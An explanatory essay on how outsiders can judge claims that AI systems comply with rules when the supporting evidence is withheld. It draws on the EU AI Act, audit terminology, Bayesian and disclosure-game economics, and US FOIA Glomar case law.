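# Assessing claims that an AI system complies with the rules when the evidence is withheld

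## What a claim of compliance says and what outsiders would need to check it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say that their models comply with all applicable rules, and governments say the same about the systems they buy and run. A compliance claim is an assertion that an AI system, its developer or its use meets some set of rules, which the speaker may spell out or leave implied. Whoever makes the claim often keeps the supporting evidence secret. That evidence might be test results, contracts, records of use or legal opinions. Anyone who cannot see it is an outsider, usually including journalists, paying customers and ordinary legislators as well as the general public. Outsiders still have to decide how far to rely on the claim when they buy the system, write laws about it or live with its decisions.

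*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave AI policy its usual framing of the problem. The paper grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, and its authors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Over 80 AI organisations had published statements of principle, but outsiders had little means of finding out whether they acted on them. The authors observed that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technologies and institutions that surround flying, not because of the company's publicity about safety.

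"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that are precise enough to be false and that can be assessed with evidence and argument. Some of its ten recommendations concerned institutions, such as a task force on third-party audits (examinations by a body independent of both developer and customer) and rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws. Others concerned software, such as logs that let investigators reconstruct an accident, or hardware, such as security features in AI chips. One asked governments to pay for computing power so that academics could test the industry's claims. The paper acknowledged in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

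### What a checkable claim contains

One example in the 2020 paper comes very close to the opening sentence: the claim that a developer built a system "in accordance with our organization's ethical principles and relevant laws". Brundage and colleagues remark that, for a complex system, substantiating it would probably take a wide variety of mechanisms. It is easy to see why. The sentence bundles together dozens of smaller claims and identifies none of them. Set beside it an invented alternative:

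> From January to June 2026, the benefits agency used version 3.2 of the screening model to choose claims for review. In that use, the model met sections 4 to 9 of the state's published testing rule. An independent laboratory found this from the agency's full decision logs.

This claim could also be false, but a sceptic could start checking it by reading the rule, asking whether the agency still runs version 3.2, and finding out who pays the laboratory. The claim names the rules, the system and its version, the uses and the period, the evidence, and whoever judged the evidence. If any of these were left out, the claim could be wrong in a way that an outsider could not detect.

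Version and period matter more for AI than for most products, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The word "complies" can also cover both past results and future use, which need different checks. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this kind of checking, reserves "verification" for confirming that claims about what has already happened are true. "Validation" confirms only that claims about a future use are plausible. A test in March can verify that a model refused certain requests in March, but the claim that it will keep refusing them inside a new product can only be validated.

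The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, offers a ready-made form for a better claim. It provides for a declaration of conformity for high-risk systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring. According to the Act's *Annex V*, the declaration must identify the system unambiguously, name the provider, and state that the provider alone is responsible for issuing it. It must cite the technical standards used and, where an outside body took part, name that body, describe the procedure and identify the certificate. It must also be dated and signed, and give the signatory's position. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes on responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the document up to date. The declaration makes clear which system is covered and who is accountable, but it provides less evidence of compliance, since Annex V does not require test results or any account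 of where or how anyone has used the system.

### How a true claim can leave an outsider no wiser

A truthful claim of compliance may still give an outsider almost no information. The simplest reason is that the rules may exempt the system. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", an exclusion that *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) quotes and criticises. Because no provision of the Act applies to such a system, its owner can truthfully say that it complies with every applicable provision.

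A system excluded from the AI Act is still subject to other law. Recital 24 of the Act justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activity, and that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Vogiatzoglou adds that EU data protection law still applies to many security systems, for instance where an internet provider first collected the data.

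The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. Under the recital, an excluded system comes within the Act if police use it, even temporarily, and a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. Official summaries can blur this. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the exempt systems as those "developed exclusively" for such purposes, whereas the legal test depends on sale and use. An outsider who does not know how a system is used cannot tell whether it is excluded. The boundary is also hard to draw. Vogiatzoglou points out that member states have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover border management. The same article also suggests there may be less abuse than the wording permits, because a supplier that wanted to benefit from the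 exclusion would have to build a separate system for security customers alone, which might not be profitable.

A claim of compliance can also be true but uninformative because the relevant rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date of the rules for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. In December 2026, the maker of a hiring tool can therefore truthfully say that it complies with all applicable rules of the Act while meeting none of the high-risk requirements. Most of the technical standards that would detail those requirements do not exist yet. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published one standard by October 2026.

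Who wrote the rules also matters. Several AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the developer's own rules for testing models and deciding when to add safeguards or halt. Outsiders can at least read these frameworks, but a company that writes its own test can set the pass mark at the level it has already reached. ISO/IEC defines a "specified requirement" as any stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed, so a finding of conformity does not show how demanding the requirement was.

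Outsiders cannot always read the rules, either. On 30 October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 60 pages it had found about a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before release. The campaign group Protect Democracy had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone ask for federal records. The group posted the government's index of the withheld records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes one entry as a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office cited exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberation. A developer that announced its compliance with this framework would be claiming to follow a text that the public has never seen.

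Deciding which rules are "applicable" to an AI system requires legal judgment. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department, in guidance issued in December 2026, relies on existing law and disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of the technology. A company's lawyers therefore have to work out which statutes on fraud, discrimination or privacy apply to a given system, and they normally give their answer in confidence. Anyone who reads "all applicable rules" learns only that someone drew up a list. The same difficulty affects military contracts that permit "lawful" use, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon.

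### False claims, unsupported claims and claims nothing could settle

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how one party could check another's large AI projects, separates two problems. A party might misreport what it did, or it might truthfully report something that breaks the rules. Detecting a misreport requires independent knowledge of the facts, but any member of the public could detect a truthfully reported breach by comparing the declaration with the rule, if both were published. If a party says only "we comply", even this simple comparison is impossible, because the party hasn't declared any facts.

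Other claims are true but unsupported. The logs show no violations and the lawyers were right, but outsiders will never find out. They cannot tell such a claim from a false one, which puts honest claimants at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that careful developers bear higher safety costs, while less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less.

Some claims cannot be settled, even with full access to the evidence. The typical developer promises that Brundage and colleagues listed in 2020 include one to follow the company's own data usage protocols and another to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests". Auditors with every company file could rule on the first promise, but they would still disagree about the second, because nobody has fixed what would count against it. Releasing more documents would not help unless the claimant first rewrote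 the promise to specify what would break it.

The 2020 paper borrows a method from aviation and nuclear engineering that helps to distinguish these cases. Engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that links the two. Secrecy usually restricts the evidence most. A ministry that cannot publish its test data could often still publish a precise claim and the argument for it. For example, it could argue that an error rate below 1 per cent on a named test is enough to satisfy section 5 of the rule. Outsiders could then judge whether the hidden evidence, if it is as the ministry describes, would prove the claim. This check falls well short of proof, but it exposes bad arguments, which are common.

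### Who did the checking

A provider's own check is easily confused with an independent one, and an ISO/IEC standard has separate terms for them. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the system, or by an outside consultant under its control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the system. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the system. The standard calls a provider's own statement of conformity a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for third parties, but neither is a legal guarantee.

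The claimant knows the system best and has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A customer has reason to look hard, but mainly at what matters to the customer. A police force that buys face recognition software wants to find suspects, and may think less about the people it wrongly stops. The standard counts product regulators as second parties, along with customers, because they act for consumers and the public. An independent body has neither the claimant's interests nor the customer's, but it depends on what others let it see. This is why the auditing proposal of 2026 grades audits partly by how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

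### Why claimants withhold the evidence

Four grounds come up again and again, and each has a respectable case behind it.

Governments restrict classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know, because evidence can reveal how they obtained it. In 1927 the British government read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet diplomatic service then changed to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read. An agency that published the logs of an AI system for sorting intercepted messages would run the same risk, since its targets could work out which channels it monitors.

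The law protects trade secrets only while they stay secret. A developer that publishes its training methods to prove compliance cannot make them secret again, and its rivals can use years of its work for free. This argument for withholding evidence is weaker when the secret is the rule a public body uses to decide how to treat people. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the lawsuit *Cahoo*, over MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. The plaintiffs asked for the system's decision trees, and asked who had made each change to them and why. The private contractors replied that the decision trees and business rules were trade secrets.

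With frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, the worry is that published evidence would help people misuse them. A complete safety report would include the requests that got past the model's safeguards, and readers could use these to repeat the attack until the developer fixed the weakness. Brundage and colleagues record that developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models towards chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

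The remaining ground for withholding evidence is personal data, since evidence about how a system treats people consists largely of facts about those people. In *Cahoo*, the agency objected to producing individual files or a list of the roughly 44,000 claimants affected, citing a state confidentiality statute and a federal regulation. Publishing the list could have revealed to neighbours and employers who had come under suspicion. But the plaintiffs could have used the system's rules to look for unlawful logic and the files to look for unlawful outcomes, and the contractors' and the agency's objections together covered both.

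Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse were justifiable, but warned that these concerns create an incentive to evade scrutiny. As a rough test, an outsider can ask whether the reason given for withholding something fits what is withheld. Privacy is a reason to withhold names, but a poor one for withholding an error rate. The risk of misuse may justify withholding a working attack, but hardly the title of the rule that the system is supposed to meet. Outside classified work, it is hard to think of a reason to withhold the version number or the identity of the checker.

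Nor does withholding evidence from the public mean withholding it from everyone. Companies routinely open sensitive files to financial auditors and prospective buyers, and Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors publish summaries or redacted reports (with passages removed) while company boards and some regulators receive the full text. For secret government uses there may also be a watchdog, an official body that reviews an agency's conduct and whose staff hold security clearances. Contracts and statutes vary, but the usual positions are roughly these:

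| Who | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The claim, published policies, summaries or redacted reports | The underlying evidence |
| Customer | The contract, the documentation, the system's behaviour in the customer's own use | Training methods, other customers' uses |
| Auditor | Non-public material that the developer agrees to show | Anything outside the agreed scope, including most classified uses |
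| Regulator | What the law entitles it to demand, sometimes the full audit report | Uses outside its remit, such as purely military ones under the AI Act |
| Cleared watchdog | Classified records of the agency it reviews | The developer's internal files, unless the agency holds them |

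## How much an unsupported claim should persuade

An outsider who sees only the claim can still work out how far it ought to change their mind. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about revising beliefs in the light of new evidence. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

> posterior odds = prior odds × P(claim | compliant) ÷ P(claim | not compliant)

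The prior odds are what the outsider believed before hearing the claim. Someone who gives a developer a 70% chance of complying holds odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. P(claim | compliant) is the probability that a developer would claim compliance if it did comply, and P(claim | not compliant) is the probability that it would claim compliance if it did not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The posterior odds are what the outsider should believe after hearing the claim.

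### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An outsider thinks that 70% of AI developers comply with a certain testing rule, and has no other information about whether a particular developer does. Of the developers that comply, 99% say they do, and so do 95% of those that don't comply. Out of 1,000 developers, 693 of the 700 compliant ones and 285 of the 300 others make the claim. A developer that makes it therefore has a 693 in 978 chance of complying, or about 71%, so the claim raises the outsider's estimate by about one percentage point.

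How much the claim should persuade depends only on the ratio of 99% to 95%, which is about 1.04. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and this claim is very nearly neutral. Its absence would be far more informative. Only 7 compliant developers and 15 non-compliant ones fail to make the claim, so if a developer conspicuously avoids saying that it complies, belief in its compliance should drop from 70% to about 32%.

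Suppose the developer makes the claim and also passes an independent audit, which 95% of compliant developers and 20% of non-compliant ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, and belief that the developer complies rises from 71% to about 92%. If the auditor is lax and passes 80% of non-compliant developers, belief rises only to about 74%. Both auditors would issue the same certificate, so an outsider who thinks either kind is equally likely to have signed it should end up at about 82%. It is therefore worth finding out how often an auditor fails anyone, particularly if the auditor depends on the developer's fees.

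Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the audit adds evidence beyond the developer's claim. If the auditor mostly repeated what the developer said, the certificate adds little, and belief should stay close to 71%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing directly by making it, whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener can believe such statements. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability but the employer does not. If Sally would be unhappy in any job that didn't suit her ability, the employer can ask her, because she has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her answer. A developer whose customers insist on compliance is in the second position, which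 is why the numerical example has 95% of non-compliant developers making the claim.

Interests often overlap in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender who wants the receiver to act somewhat differently from how the receiver would choose to. In equilibrium the sender reveals only a range containing the truth, and the message can be more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. Farrell and Rabin describe a version in which Sally would like to seem slightly more able than she is. She can't credibly report an exact score, but she can credibly choose between a few broad categories, because claiming the next one up would put her in a job she can't do.

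For the same reason, some statements by developers deserve belief without evidence. A company that tells a hospital not to use its model for setting drug doses is giving up a sale to avoid a disaster that neither side wants. Customers have much less reason to trust the same company's statement that it complies with all applicable rules.

### What makes a claim costly to fake

A claim carries weight if the speaker has reason not to make it falsely. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three deterrents to lying: penalties when a random check exposes the lie, the work of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. In Kartik's model, senders come close to telling the truth as these deterrents become very strong. When the deterrents are moderate, nearly every sender exaggerates and the receiver allows for it. A developer that truthfully reports meeting 47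 of 50 requirements may therefore seem worse than it is, because readers are used to companies that exaggerate.

A penalty deters lying only to the extent that someone is likely to discover the lie. Suppose a false claim would win a developer $50 million of business, and the fine for making it is $200 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine is $10 million, so lying is profitable. It stays profitable until the chance of discovery reaches 25%. Withholding the evidence lowers that chance, so even a severe legal penalty for false safety statements may then deter very little.

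Specific claims are riskier to fake because if an AI developer names the model version, the rule and the laboratory, a former employee or a rival can contradict the details. Suppose that 90% of compliant developers would sign such a claim, but only 30% of non-compliant ones would risk it. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the claim raises the outsider's belief that the developer complies from 70% to about 88%, without any test results. But the outsider needs some reason to think that the threat of exposure is real.

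*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows how a warranty can stand in for evidence. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see when it breaks down, and a promise to pay for breakdowns costs the maker of a bad car more. An AI company could similarly promise to cover its customers' losses if a regulator finds a breach. The promise works only if breaches are discovered, so it is worth less for a system that operates in secret.

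*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related problem, in which a state developing powerful AI tries to convince another that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. The paper adapts several kinds of costly signal from the study of war, and two of them carry over easily to companies. A company can "tie its hands" by arranging to incur a penalty if its claim proves false, as it does when it offers a warranty. It can also spend money up front that it can't recover, whether or not the claim is true. Such sunk costs are weaker evidence of compliance, because a dishonest developer may gain as much as an honest one from being believed, and so be equally willing to pay.

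Reputation can also discourage lying. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Sobel that a sender who deals with the same receiver repeatedly may be more honest to build credibility. An agency with a long record of claims that later proved true has earned some trust, but that record should count for little if nobody could have caught it lying.

### Reading silence

A developer's refusal to show its evidence should count heavily against it, according to a well-known argument in economics. Grossman illustrates the argument with a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will speak up as well, and the reasoning continues down to the empty box. Economists call this "unraveling".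 Milgrom similarly concluded that when a salesman can conceal facts but not misstate them, buyers should respond to any omission with what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism. If the same argument applies to AI, every compliant developer would publish its evidence, so outsiders should conclude that a developer that withholds it is not compliant.

*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) sets out four assumptions behind this result: the audience knows that the company has the information, disclosure is free, disclosure is credible, and both sides correctly anticipate how the other will behave. American streetcar companies in the 1890s came close to meeting the first three. No law made them publish their earnings, but a respected financial newspaper started a quarterly supplement that would print them. About 75% of the companies gave their earnings for the first issue, and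 almost all had done so by the eighth, in November 1896. As more companies disclosed, the average profitability of those still withholding fell. Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to companies learning how investors would interpret silence.

AI developers meet these conditions much less well. Outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a given test, and publishing the results may expose trade secrets or help attackers. Milgrom noted in 1981 that the argument assumes buyers can tell when the seller is withholding information, and suggested studying what happens when they cannot. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information. In Dye's best-known model, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can pretend to be uninformed. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies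 this inability to prove a lack of evidence as a common reason unraveling fails.

An innocent reason for withholding works in much the same way. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that Dye's model is equivalent to one in which disclosure costs some senders nothing and others an infinite amount, and outsiders can't see which. A secrecy law can impose something close to an infinite cost. If 60% of the 1,000 invented developers must withhold their evidence whatever it shows, and the rest withhold it only if they are non-compliant, then 420 compliant developers and all 300 non-compliant ones withhold it. About 58% of those 720 comply, so silence lowers the outsider's belief from 70% to 58%, which is still far above zero. If the developer also claims to comply, belief rises to about 59%, so the usual combination of a confident claim and secret evidence should leave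 the outsider slightly less trusting than before.

The result depends heavily on how common the innocent reason is. If the law kept only 10% of developers from publishing their evidence, belief would fall to about 19%, and if it kept 90% from publishing, to about 68%. The more honest developers have to keep quiet, the less their silence distinguishes them from dishonest ones. It is often worth checking whether the law really prevents a particular developer from publishing, for instance by finding out whether it or its competitors under the same law have published similar evidence before.

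Bertomeu and colleagues find that unraveling can still produce full disclosure at moderate costs when very bad outcomes are fairly common, because a decent company will pay a good deal to avoid being mistaken for a very bad one. Penalties for silence can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a later model by Dye in which sellers who stay silent must compensate buyers who overpaid. Higher damages lead to less disclosure in this model, because buyers who expect compensation worry less about silence.

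People tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good information and held back bad. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders seldom get such feedback about a secret AI system, since they may never learn what the withheld evidence showed.

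### Choosing what to show

Developers usually publish some evidence, and they choose which. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this idea. Senders could show one or three pieces of genuine evidence, from a pool that held between that number and 50 pieces. With a larger pool, senders showed more favourable evidence and receivers became more sceptical, as the theory predicts, though still not sceptical enough. Receivers made errors of similar size about hidden and hand-picked evidence, but hand-picking distorted their judgments more overall because senders did it far more often. A minority of senders refused to show flattering evidence when the truth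 was bad.

In the running example, selective publication can make even a genuine pass from a strict auditor weak evidence. Suppose a developer hires ten strict auditors, whose verdicts are independent, and publishes a single pass. Each auditor passes only 20% of non-compliant developers, but about 89% of such developers will get at least one pass out of ten. An outsider who knows that all ten audits took place should therefore raise their estimate that the developer complies from 71% to only about 73%. With three auditors the figure is 83%, and with one it is the original 92%.

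Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of items does little when the pool is large, because senders already fill their quota with favourable ones. For AI audits, a more promising rule would require developers to name the auditor and the test before the result is known, or at least to state how many audits they commissioned. Farina and colleagues caution that measures against selection can also have unintended consequences. Selection is also hard to detect, and a developer could run its tests privately first, then announce only the ones it expects to pass.

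### When nobody knows the numbers

An obvious objection is that all these percentages are guesses. Nobody knows what share of AI developers break the rules, and those that hide it best never enter the count. Auditors' error rates are mostly unknown as well. The objection is right about precision, and anyone who announces that a real company has a 71% chance of complying is pretending to knowledge they don't have. But several conclusions survive quite large changes in the numbers. The table repeats the example from four starting beliefs, with the claim made in every case:

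| Belief before | Claim only | Claim and strict audit | Claim and lax audit | Claim and withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 68% | 35% | 21% |
| 50% | 51% | 83% | 55% | 38% |
| 70% | 71% | 92% | 74% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

The bare claim should raise an outsider's confidence that the system complies by at most about one percentage point, whatever their starting belief. The effect stays small even if the assumed error rates are quite wrong. If only 80% of non-compliant developers would make the claim, instead of 95%, an outsider who began 70% confident should still go no higher than 74%.

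Running the calculation backwards shows what someone must be assuming. A legislator whose confidence in compliance rises from 50% to 90% because of a press release is giving the release a likelihood ratio of 9. That makes sense only if at most 11% of non-compliant companies would have issued the same release, an assumption few people would defend if they had to state it.

Bayes' rule also means that not every possible outcome can be reassuring. Before an audit, the outsider's belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is. If a pass from the strict auditor would raise belief from 70% to 92%, a fail must lower it, in this case to about 13%. Similarly, a ministry that says a published audit would have vindicated it cannot consistently say that the audit's absence means nothing, unless it would have withheld a good result as readily as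 a bad one.

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on what to check. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other closer to their own view on average. A company's supporters and critics therefore both have reason to prefer a strict auditor to a lax one, if they are sincere about what they expect the audit to find.

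## Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist

Outsiders can draw some conclusion from withheld evidence when they know that someone is withholding it. American agencies can sometimes keep them from knowing this by refusing to say whether the evidence exists.

According to OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal FOIA ombudsman, an agency must release requested records unless it reasonably foresees harm to an interest, such as national security or personal privacy, that one of nine exemptions protects. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in court, where the agency must justify what it withholds. The process is slow, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and that the backlog reached an all-time high.

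In an ordinary refusal, the agency searches for the records, decides what to withhold and cites an exemption. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to file a Vaughn index, which lists the withheld documents and the exemption claimed for each. The D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington that decided most of the leading cases, says an agency must usually acknowledge that the information exists and give "specific, non-conclusory justifications" for withholding it. The White House refused Protect Democracy's request in this ordinary way, so the public at least knows that the voluntary framework for reviewing AI models exists and, according to Bot Mutiny, is dated 31 July 2026.

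A Glomar response gives the requester much less. The agency says that it can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. It ordinarily doesn't search for them, and it files no index. It can also split a request, handling its unclassified files normally and giving a Glomar response for the rest.

### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the Soviet military could not find it. American intelligence located the wreck, and the CIA arranged for a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to raise it. The billionaire Howard Hughes supplied the cover story that the ship would mine the seabed. Burglars later stole papers about the arrangement from Hughes's office, and the press reported the operation in early 1975 although the CIA had tried to stop it.

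Harriet Phillippi, a journalist interested in those attempts, asked the CIA for records of its contacts with the media. The CIA replied that whether any such records existed was itself secret. Wagner recounts in *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse* that a CIA lawyer had to devise an answer that would keep the secret without lying.

The trial judge read two sealed sworn statements from the government and ruled for the CIA. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). The court compared Phillippi's request to one for a document that reads either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not", and accepted that the government might sometimes be entitled to withhold such a document. But before a judge could consider evidence in private, the CIA had to explain its reasons publicly, in as much detail as possible, and let Phillippi test them.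 One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute already allowed it to refuse. The majority replied that this reading would exempt the agency from FOIA completely.

The CIA's refusal did not last, although people often remember the case as a victory for the agency. The D.C. Circuit's second ruling in *Phillippi v. CIA*, in 1981, records that the new Carter administration dropped the refusal after the case went back to the trial court. In May 1977 the government acknowledged the CIA's role, ending the original Glomar response after about two years.

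### How a court reviews the response

In *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit set out the test that courts in Washington still apply. Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, had asked the CIA for all its records about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose murder in 1948 set off riots in Bogotá. The CIA gave a Glomar response.

The agency has to begin with an affidavit. In Wolf's case, a CIA official swore that any answer could reveal to foreign intelligence services whom the agency was watching, discourage potential informants and offend friendly governments. The CIA relied on both Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, though either would have been enough.

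The judge then decides whether the exemption applies, but must give "substantial weight" to what the agency says about national security. The agency's justification only has to appear "logical" or "plausible". A judge can uphold the response without thinking that harm is likely, because courts accept that any prediction of harm to national security is partly speculative.

The requester can reply with evidence that contradicts the affidavit or shows bad faith. The requester can also argue that the government has already disclosed the secret, which courts call official acknowledgement. The requester must identify an earlier disclosure that is as specific as the information requested, matches it, and was made public through an official and documented release. The secret in a Glomar case is only whether records exist, so an official statement that they exist can defeat the response even if it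 doesn't reveal what they contain.

Wolf won a small victory on this point. In 1948 the CIA's director had read aloud to a congressional committee from dispatches that mentioned Gaitán. The court held that the CIA had thereby acknowledged the existence of only those dispatches. The CIA could still argue that their contents were exempt from disclosure.

### Why the answer has to be the same either way

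Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses an AI model to monitor four of ten messaging services, and ten people each ask about a different one. If the agency truthfully told six of them that it had no records and refused to answer the other four, its refusals would identify the monitored services. It can keep them secret only by giving everyone the same answer.

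A response that is equally likely whether or not records exist has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change an outsider's beliefs about whether they exist. It shouldn't change beliefs about compliance either, because an agency that follows its AI rules gives the same response as one that breaks them or one that has no AI system. The unraveling argument doesn't apply either, since outsiders don't know whether the agency has anything to disclose.

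A Glomar response can also hide the fact that a required record does not exist. If a rule requires an agency to assess an AI system before using it, an admission that it has no assessment of a system already in use would be strong evidence of a breach. An index that listed no assessment would also suggest a breach.

All this assumes that the agency is consistent, which outsiders usually can't check. An agency with embarrassing records has more reason than others to prefer a response that doesn't require it to index what it withholds, so anyone who suspects selective use should treat the response as weak evidence that such records exist. Agencies also change their practice. The Black Vault's *Intellipedia Now Off Limits* (2023) reports that between 31 May and 2 June 2023 the NSA gave Glomar responses to 22 of the site's requests about Intellipedia, an internal encyclopedia that US intelligence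 agencies share. Some of the requests were years old, and the responses were a significant departure from the NSA's past practice.

### When officials have already spoken

In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill targeted individuals. The CIA gave a Glomar response, saying that any answer would reveal whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had "an intelligence interest" in them. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit's decision depended on what officials had said in public. President Obama had discussed the strikes in an online forum. Leon Panetta, as CIA director, had told an audience they were "very precise". John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said that the United States carried them out "in full accordance with the law".

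None of the officials had said that the CIA itself flew the drones, but the ACLU's request covered drone strikes by any part of the government. Once the President had acknowledged that the United States carried out such strikes, the court found it implausible that an intelligence agency had no interest in them. It also could not believe that Panetta had vouched for the strikes' precision without the CIA having a single document about them. The judges declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

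Three years after its request, the ACLU had won only the right to go on to the next stage, in which the CIA had to describe its records in some form and then argue about exemptions. The court also left open a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits to having records but won't count or describe them. It would accept this only in unusual circumstances and with a particularly persuasive affidavit.

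| Response | Does the agency admit that records exist? | What the requester learns about them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal | Yes | Usually an index of the withheld records |
| "No number, no list" | Yes | Nothing more |
| Glomar response | No | Nothing, though in court the agency must explain why |

The D.C. Circuit's *James Connell, III v. CIA* (2024) shows how much it matters who made the statement. In 2014 the Senate's intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation into CIA detention, which said that 14 detainees had "remained under the operational control of the CIA" after their transfer to Guantánamo Bay in 2006. James Connell, a lawyer for one of them, asked for records about that control. The CIA released two documents with redactions, withheld a third, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any others (a Glomar response).

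The committee had worked from CIA documents, and the CIA had commented on the text and taken part in declassifying it. The court still held that the summary was not an official acknowledgement, because only the agency, its parent department, the President or someone speaking with their authority can make one. Connell then argued that the summary was at least evidence that the CIA's position was implausible. The court rejected this as an "end-run" around the same rule. It conceded that the CIA could have explained itself in more detail, but upheld the response. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 June 2025, just over eight years after Connell's request.

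The federal appeals court that covers New York has been more open to outside evidence than the D.C. Circuit. In *Florez v. CIA* (2016), it held that FBI disclosures were relevant to whether the CIA could maintain a Glomar response. The D.C. Circuit found this reasoning unpersuasive in *Connell*, so a requester may do better by suing in New York.

### Vouching for a secret AI programme

Brennan's remark was a compliance claim, and he could not have made it without admitting that the strikes took place. Similarly, if the NSA's director announced that the agency's AI model for sorting intercepted calls obeyed the law, a court would probably treat this as an admission that the model existed, and a requester could then demand an index. If the director said only that everything the agency does with AI is lawful, the director would not be admitting that any particular system exists.

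Later cases suggest that vagueness protects agencies. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help, describes two rulings from 2018 in its overview *Glomar*. In one, remarks by the President's press secretary about the CIA's intelligence involvement in a raid in Yemen defeated a Glomar response. In the other, President Trump's tweets about a supposed CIA programme to arm Syrian rebels did not, because he never said unambiguously that the programme existed. Officials who want to reassure the public without opening their files therefore have a legal reason to make claims too vague for outsiders to check.

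The rule about speakers creates a similar problem. A congressional committee that has read the classified files is a much better source on whether an AI system complies with the rules than the agency's press office, but only the press office's statements could defeat a Glomar response in a Washington court. Under the reasoning in *Connell*, an AI company's announcement that it had sold a model to the CIA would not defeat one either. Requesters are somewhat better placed with the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, whose statements can bind it.

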